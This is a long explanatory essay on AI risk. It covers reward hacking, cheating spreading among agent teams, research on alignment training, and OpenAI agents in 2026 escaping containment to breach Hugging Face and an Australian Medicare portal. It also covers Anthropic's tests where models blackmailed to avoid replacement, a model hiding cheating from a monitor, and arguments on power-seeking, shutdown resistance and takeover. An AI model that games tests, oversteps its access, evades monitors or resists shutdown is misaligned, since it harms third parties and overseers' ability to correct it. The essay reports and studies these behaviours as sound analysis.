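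Harder tasks increase the incentive for reward hacking. Suppose a grader gives one point for work that passes, nothing for work that fails, and a penalty of *k* points for any cheating it catches. If it catches 40% of cheating, a model that cheats earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4*k*. A model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks scores higher by working honestly, even if there is no penalty. If it can solve only 20% of them, cheating scores higher unless the penalty is more than one point. On an impossible task honest work earns nothing, so the penalty would have to be more than 1.5 points. Developers keep giving their models harder tasks because customers will pay more for a model that can do them, so a grader that encouraged honest work may encourage cheating a year later.

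Bengio compares the problem to the way companies pay teams of lawyers to find ways of obeying the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. He was responding to LeCun's argument that societies already control powerful entities through corporate law. Suppose a developer gives an AI a goal and a safety instruction written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve the goal without violating any reasonable reading of the instruction, everything works well. If the two conflict, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and is likely to find a reading of the instruction that the developer never meant. For example, an AI told to increase a hospital's profits without harming its patients might turn away the sickest people before they became patients.

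Legislators often close a loophole after a company has used it. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence, which would be better at finding loopholes than the best legal team.

### When the model learns a different goal

A model can also acquire unintended goals when the reward is sound. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who had surviving children, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so when food was scarce. People still have that taste, which now leads them to eat ice cream whether or not it helps them have children.

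OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own agents. It trains some of them to work in teams, where cooperating on a shared task is useful and permitted. Later, agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages. OpenAI believes this began as a generalisation from the team training. That training would have given the same scores to an agent that cooperated only when it had permission and an agent that cooperated whenever it could. The difference appeared only when agents were working on separate tasks. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication then became more common during a training run, so rewards may have strengthened the habit.

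*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values. Before that training, the researchers trained the models on documents discussing a "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave. The values a model later adopted could depend on which spec its documents discussed, so someone who inspected only the alignment training could not have predicted the difference. Encouragingly, Li and colleagues also used the method to reduce misbehaviour substantially.

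### What customers pay for

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid both problems, because most buyers want a system that follows instructions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) observes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. She thinks AI could be similar. A system could try to make a supermarket chain profitable by planning and forecasting as a good manager would, without looking for every possible way to increase its profits. If more single-minded systems caused trouble for their owners, they would buy the less single-minded kind instead.

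Grace still expects the market to produce systems that pursue goals more strongly than is good for society, because some side effects would harm people other than the buyer. Developers have a strong commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals, since a customer can give one an objective and let it work out the strategy instead of paying a person to do so. This saves the most money on long tasks with little supervision. But a customer who doesn't supervise the work has to judge it by the result, and the system can make the result look better than it is.

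A bad goal can also be profitable for a while. In the argument that Grace criticises, an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue serves the company well at first, but blatantly harms society once it has enough influence. Until then, the company would have no financial reason to change the objective.

Persistence has a similar drawback. A customer who leaves an agent working overnight doesn't want it to give up at the first obstacle. But OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried increasingly risky strategies as they put more effort into reasoning.

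### How cheating spreads among agents

Companies increasingly use agents in teams that can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. They had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat.

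When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 out of 68 did. A business that pays for any software that passes its tests tells an agent much the same thing.

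Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the team's records still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it carried no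 label.

These figures don't measure how often cheating starts in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task contained a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But the experiments show a problem with testing models one at a time. A developer could find that a model cheats 7% of the time and sell it to a company that runs it in teams, where nearly every copy could cheat even though the model hasn't changed.

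### Whether alignment training carries over

Anthropic found in 2025 that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in Anthropic's own models and tried to correct it. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. What the models learned there did not carry over well to tasks in which they used software tools and acted on their own.

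Training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well was the obvious remedy, but it worked surprisingly badly. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons worked much better. Conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave good advice produced the best results for the amount of training. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

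| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice was effective with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the advice was much less like the tests. The model trained on it also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behaved well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

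Training directly on the test situations was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. A company that trained its model this way could score very well on the tests while leaving much of the problem in place. Kutasov and colleagues say the method is risky because it reduces their ability to detect misalignment. They do not claim that their better methods would prevent reward hacking if other parts of training encouraged it.

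The better methods may also work less well as models become more capable. Kutasov and colleagues have seen no sign of this, but they have no systematic evidence either way. They call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem". Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing, but they say their checks cannot rule out situations where it would choose to do something catastrophic.

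### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. An independent review by METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission.

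The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the containment was at fault. OpenAI agrees that its safeguards were inadequate, but says the agents' actions were misaligned with their tasks and that no human directed them. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Better containment might have prevented the break-in, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do.

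The incident was expensive for OpenAI. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

In the other breach, on 19 June, an OpenAI agent doing ordinary research on medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and turned to another. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files on a website for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

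OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

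Nobody at OpenAI wanted either breach, and the company had nothing to gain from them. Premise 1 was true in both cases, but the harm still happened because premise 4 was false. However, the harm was limited, and neither group of agents was trying to hurt people.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October, Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that the company had rated two of the newly disclosed cases "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Such incidents are rare among billions of runs.

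The breaches also suggest that commercial pressure leads companies to protect the products customers use, but not necessarily their internal systems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested the instructions and software controls that it uses in ChatGPT. It found that they could reduce the model's tendency to break into computer systems during the same kind of test by a factor of more than 100. The agents in both breaches were internal ones that customers never saw, and they lacked these protections.

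### The case that these are ordinary faults

Some critics accept that AI systems misbehave but deny that this is a step towards extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say that critics tell them its work will destroy the world. The book argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

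Barnett and colleagues say there is no evidence for such alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares list examples of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering their users, but Barnett and colleagues argue that people do all these things too. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its real goals were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everybody, which is possible but not plausible without specific evidence.

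Kutasov and colleagues' research gives this view some support. They think the models that resorted to blackmail were treating the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs do in science fiction. If so, the models had learned the behaviour from human writing. Giving them more stories about well-behaved AIs helped correct it. But a goal doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because that person would want different things from everyone else.

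Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every number in the model directly, so they think it is more like raising a child. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will probably grow up to agree. They argue that developers likewise do get what they train for.

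This is a strong objection to relying on evolution, but Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest a looser connection between training and behaviour. Ten thousand examples of an AI behaving well reduced misbehaviour in very similar situations by only about a third. Better examples almost eliminated the misbehaviour, however, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's eventual preferences are "practically impossible to predict".

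Grace suggests that AI may not need to learn human values perfectly, because people's values differ and a range of them may be acceptable. AI models already produce convincing human faces, and a model that learned values equally well might come close enough. She makes an important exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act on its own, since its real goals could be almost anything.

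The most practical part of the Mechanize argument is that developers can correct faults as they find them. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can sometimes resist control but is not powerful enough to take over. They note that Microsoft is already somewhere between a simple tool and a ruler of the world. They say that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them.

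The Hugging Face incident fits this description quite well. The agents caused serious trouble but could not stop OpenAI from shutting down the tests, and the company is now changing its training to reward agents for reporting impossible tasks or stopping safely. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks. But a team at OpenAI saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, and the company did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

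### Telling a fault from a goal

An ordinary fault should disappear when the developer removes its cause. For example, a model that cheats because a test is faulty should stop once the developer fixes the test. A model with its own goal would instead pursue that goal in different situations and look for new ways to achieve it when people blocked the old ones.

Most of Vaid's evidence points to a fault. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The Hugging Face agents were more persistent. When OpenAI rebuilt the system they were using to communicate, they found another way to communicate the same day. Even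 so, they were mostly still trying to pass their test.

Another sign would be a model that gave up reward for something else. One would expect a badly designed reward to lead a model to cheat for a higher score. It would be harder to blame the reward's design if a model repeatedly accepted lower scores to keep its access to computers or to prevent developers from changing it, especially if nothing in its training had encouraged this.

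A model that hides what it is doing is the hardest case, because successful repair and successful concealment can look the same. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid describes, researchers used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and based part of the model's reward on the monitor's assessment. After heavy training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to. Developers therefore need tests that they haven't used in training, and ways to examine a model that don't rely on the model's own explanations.

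Deception is already common in known incidents where AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, though these are not a random sample of what agents do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 such incidents, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its authority and used some form of deception. An agent might deceive people simply to get a better score, so deception alone does not show that it has a deeper goal. METR wants companies to record such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

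Cheating may not fully explain the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and begun gathering information, passwords and access to computers that might be useful to the whole group. These resources could help with almost any goal.

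## Why many different goals could set an AI against people

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. For example, passwords and access to computers would help an AI cheat on a test, cure a disease or commit fraud. The thesis is the main reply to the incentive argument because it doesn't depend on any person or machine having extinction as a final goal. An AI with a harmless final goal might come into conflict with people because they could switch it off or were using something it needed.

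### Means that serve almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated the idea with a chess robot in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot's only goal is to play chess, and he said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." It can't play if someone switches it off, so it will resist. More computing power would help it play, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself.

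*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls such tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Careful design might counteract them, but in his talk Omohundro doubted that simple barriers would work. If developers locked a system's code to stop it from modifying itself, a capable system would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build another program to do the work.

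The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. He then lists five things that would help with most goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that wants to cure malaria will cure fewer people if its developers retrain it to write advertisements, so it has a reason to prevent the retraining.

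An AI could resist being switched off without any fear of death, because being switched off would get in the way of its other goals. Similarly, most people have no urge to file their tax returns, but they do it because failing to file would get in the way of other things they want. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge.

Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an AI seeks. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do.

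He also allows that acquiring resources may not be worth the trouble for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has equally powerful rivals. The AI that calculates pi might cooperate with people for as long as this produced more digits, but it would stop if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

### Whether someone has to build these drives in

LeCun's public debate with Russell and Bengio in 2019 was largely about this question. LeCun argued that people seek dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and that intelligent machines would lack it unless someone built it in. Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, then disabling the person is part of the best plan for fetching the coffee, even if the robot has no hatred or survival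 instinct.

Suppose a robot is told to fetch coffee, and there is a 2% chance that a person will switch it off on its way to the kitchen. Disabling the person raises the robot's chance of success from 98% to 100%, so it will do this if its objective includes no penalty for doing so. LeCun answered that engineers would obviously add safeguards to the objective, and that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee. A penalty for disabling the person would be enough to protect them if it were larger than 2% of the value of a successful delivery.

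As Russell argued, self-preservation can arise without anyone building it in, though LeCun was right that a suitable penalty can outweigh it. But the penalty would also have to cover locking the kitchen door, hiding the switch and every other way of preventing the person from interfering. Such a penalty is easiest to add when engineers write the objective themselves, but developers of modern AI models have to instil safeguards through training, which does not always produce the goals they intended.

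### The mathematics of staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to show that the concern does not come from imagining machines as people. In a small example of their central idea, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose among outcomes B, C and D. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, staying on is best in three cases out of four.

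Turner and colleagues don't need to assume any particular spread of values. Any four different values, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give outcome A the highest value, and the other 18 make it best to stay on. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" goals favour an action, they mean that it is best in more than half of such assignments, whatever the values are. If staying on gave access to 999 outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 999 cases out of 1,000.

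They define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in state *s*,

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, and *γ* is the discount factor. The average covers all the goals the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two such states has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers is 2/3 on average.

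The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. Moving left into a ghost ends the game, while a player that moves away can still reach thousands of situations. Turner and colleagues prove that staying alive is the better choice under most ways of assigning rewards to these situations, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice and can see everything relevant in a world with a finite number of states. The shutdown result applies to an agent that cares about its average reward over the very long run. An agent that cared only about its next reward would have no general reason to keep its options open. The result also requires that shutdown be permanent and that the options that remain after staying on include a match for those the agent gives up.

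The proof also falls well short of showing that AI would cause human extinction. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### How strong the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that the goals of a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, are random. He assumes that Sia is no more likely to want one outcome than another, and that learning how much Sia wants one outcome reveals nothing about how much it wants the others. Under these assumptions, if Sia faces a single decision between two actions with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

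He does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her own desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. But these tendencies can be weak. In one of his examples, her chances of choosing each of three possible actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. He points out that someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either.

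A tendency to keep options open can lead Sia to risk her life. Suppose she can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again each time she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she will usually prefer to play, despite the one-in-six chance of death in each round. Gallow also doubts that killing everyone would keep Sia's options open, because living people might present her with more decisions than an empty planet would.

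Gallow's result about single decisions is less damaging to the thesis than it looks. Money and survival are useful because of what an agent can do with them later, and a single decision leaves out those later choices. A bigger problem for the thesis is that useful things may not be worth the effort of getting them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

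In the small example, suppose the four outcomes have random values between 0 and 1, and resisting shutdown subtracts 0.25 from the value of any outcome the agent reaches by staying on. Staying on is then best only about half the time, compared with three quarters without the penalty. If the agent could choose among 99 outcomes after staying on, it would be best 74% of the time. More options make staying on more likely to be best, but a large enough penalty can still outweigh them.

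In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends part of the thesis against Gallow. He describes an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, including results that are only probable. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position expands the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will accept some risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

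In practice, gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. A bank robber gains money but may lose their freedom, and which matters more depends on what the robber wants. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis often predicts little. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. If he is right, good behavior from today's weak systems might not be much evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

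*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute about random goals by treating people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size is not enough to predict what an AI will do.

### Why training matters

Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Alexander Turner, the 2019 theorem's lead author, later became a sharp critic of this kind of counting argument. In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he calls himself an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them.

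He was mainly attacking the argument that more goals are compatible with pretending to be aligned than with sincerely being aligned, so training will probably produce AIs that only pretend. Quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, he compared this to reasoning about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from examples. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples give wrong answers to new sums, so someone counting functions would expect the network to fail, but in practice networks learn to add.

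Turner's essay doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. When a reader asked about training powerful models for a very long time on varied tasks and rewarding them for results, Turner conceded that this might be very unwise, because developers who train a model to act as an agent may well succeed. But he added that it still wasn't obvious to him that this would lead to disaster by default. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks, so his reassurance about older language models applies to less of the industry than it did in 2024.

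Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection, using himself as an example. He would much rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to the two actions would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her would increase the number of criminal possibilities without making him any more dangerous. Likewise, he argues, a superintelligence with a reasonable ability to learn morality would not need luck to avoid harmful goals.

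He also argues that the count depends on how one describes the options. Suppose the developers replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland contains ten states, each a different way of counting sheep, and staying in the outside world leads to only three outcomes, counting outcomes implies that the agent will prefer Dreamland in ten cases out of 13. It also implies that developers could make an AI safe by offering it more ways to count sheep. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

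This is a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast, but Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument can still hold. It doesn't depend on counting goals if an AI has a goal that concerns the outside world and takes time to achieve. An agent that a company has trained to finish a research project will usually fail if someone switches it off halfway. Training AIs to be considerate therefore makes dangerous goals less likely, but companies also want results, and training for those makes dangerous goals more likely.

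Developers could penalise power-seeking whenever they see it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this might teach a model to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching closely, because power often helps it get results that earn rewards.

Thorstad is more optimistic because language models understand what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that such models don't take instructions too literally, but weaker evidence about how they would act. Some of the Hugging Face agents, for example, recognised that their attack was probably unauthorised but carried on.

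### Whether an AI would protect its goals

If an AI allowed its developers to change its goals, they could correct a bad one whenever they found it. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that a rational agent needn't resist such changes, because being rational about means requires it to take the steps its current goals need. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a current goal. For example, a woman who gives up her ambition to become a concert pianist isn't irrational when she stops practising.

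The argument works well for someone who changes their mind, but it is less reassuring when the change is still in the future. If the woman badly wants to become a pianist and learns that a pill will remove the ambition tomorrow, refusing the pill is an obvious way to pursue the goal she has today. An AI that planned ahead could see retraining the same way. Gallow, who rejects most of Bostrom's list, considers preserving one's desires the most plausible item on it.

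Bostrom describes cases in which an agent would willingly change its goals. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals with it. Developers could also try to give an AI a final goal of accepting correction. If this succeeded, the AI would have a reason to preserve that goal too.

### Models that face replacement

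In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 AI models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model managed email for an invented company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

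The researchers then varied the scenario to find out why. When models faced neither replacement nor a conflict over their goal, they almost never blackmailed anyone. But many still did when they were going to be replaced by a model that shared their goal. The theory of instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain this, because an AI that cared only about American industry should have accepted a successor that would pursue the same goal just as well. Bostrom had pointed out that software agents may have little reason to preserve a particular copy of themselves. The result fits better with Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that the models were acting out the kind of story in which an AI fights for its life.

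The scenarios were also contrived, as Anthropic acknowledged. The researchers gave the models damaging information about the person who threatened them and left them few other ways to avoid being replaced. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it stated that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as an act for the researchers, although a model's statements are not a reliable measure of its beliefs.

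Kutasov and colleagues were able to reduce the blackmail, which shows that its cause was at least partly correctable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a 2023 experiment that is more relevant to the theory. In that experiment, the language models that researchers had trained to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. This suggests that power was useful for winning, but a game may reward the pursuit of power more than ordinary work does.

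### From seeking power to killing everyone

Many people seek some power without wanting to rule the world. Thorstad finds money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The arguments for instrumental convergence mostly support the first. Even the third doesn't imply extinction, because people could lose power and survive.

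An AI could cause human extinction in pursuit of its goals only if it could win a conflict with people. No present system could, since AI still depends on people for electricity and chips. The argument therefore depends on future systems that are far more capable and have machines to do the physical work. Bostrom also notes that other powerful AIs would complicate such an AI's plans in ways nobody fully understands.

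People would also have to be a threat or an obstacle to the AI's goals. This is the best supported of the steps, because people are clearly a threat as long as they can switch an AI off, retrain it or build a rival with different goals. But the threat shrinks as the AI grows stronger. An AI that could easily defeat humanity might have little to fear from it, while an AI that had reason to fear people might lose if it attacked them. Gallow adds that people's response to an attack would be hard to predict, which gives an agent that dislikes leaving things to chance a reason not to attack. This motive would be most dangerous when an AI was strong enough to defeat people but they could still threaten its goals.

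Finally, the AI would have to lose less by killing people than by leaving them alone or merely taking away their power. Suppose an AI values its project at 1,000,000 units and people have a one-in-10,000 chance of stopping it. If it leaves them free, it loses 100 units on average. If it can use 20 units to disarm them and reduce the chance to one in a million, its average loss falls to 21 units. Killing everyone would be better for the AI only if it lost less than 21 units by doing so.

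This is the weakest step, because even a slight concern for people could change the result. If killing everyone took 15 units, six fewer than disarming them, the AI would still spare them if it valued their survival at more than six units, or six millionths of the value of its project. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to an argument of this kind. They observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere.

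But a slight concern for people would protect them only if sparing them took little away from the AI's project. Bostrom writes that people might be threats to an AI but are "certainly" physical resources, and they also live on land and use energy that the AI could use for other things. If these resources were worth another 1,000 units to the project, the AI would have to value people's survival at more than 1,006 units to spare them. An AI that valued it at less might kill people without ever deciding to attack them, for example by building over the farms that feed them.

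## Whether a superintelligence would gain from keeping people alive

An AI that wanted people's land and energy might still do better by keeping people alive, if they produced more for it than it could get from those resources without them. Premise 5 of the incentive argument depends on this. Someone who keeps hens for their eggs has a reason to feed them even without liking them, but only while the eggs are worth more than the feed and the yard has no better use.

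### Comparative advantage

People might still have something to sell to an AI that could do everything better than they can. Under the standard economic theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, explains the theory with two imaginary countries before arguing that it won't protect anyone. Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns:

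| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| **Sylvania** | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still get 30 of each, but Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

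The same could be true of people and a superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays $300 to an accountant who takes twice as long. They also imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than people can, but controlling repair robots would take computing power that it could use to find primes. It might do better to trade with people for the repairs, perhaps offering the formula for a vaccine. As it got better at finding primes, it would lose more of them by doing its own repairs.

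This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can work without computer chips, so an AI short of chips could save some by hiring them. But people need energy, and an AI short of energy would get more work out of each unit by using it in its own machines. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They suggest that a powerful AI might end the energy shortage by developing fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the scarce resource. But an AI short of chips would want to build more chip factories, which also need land, water and electricity.

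### Land, sunlight and horses

In the hot dog example, a country's only alternative to trade is working alone. Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence could also take what the other side owns. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If seizing Sylvania's farms and bakeries would save it five hours, Freedonia would be better off seizing them, and it might have no further use for the Sylvanians. Europeans in the Americas could have traded with the inhabitants and left them their land, but they often took it instead. Yudkowsky points out that the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than their land.

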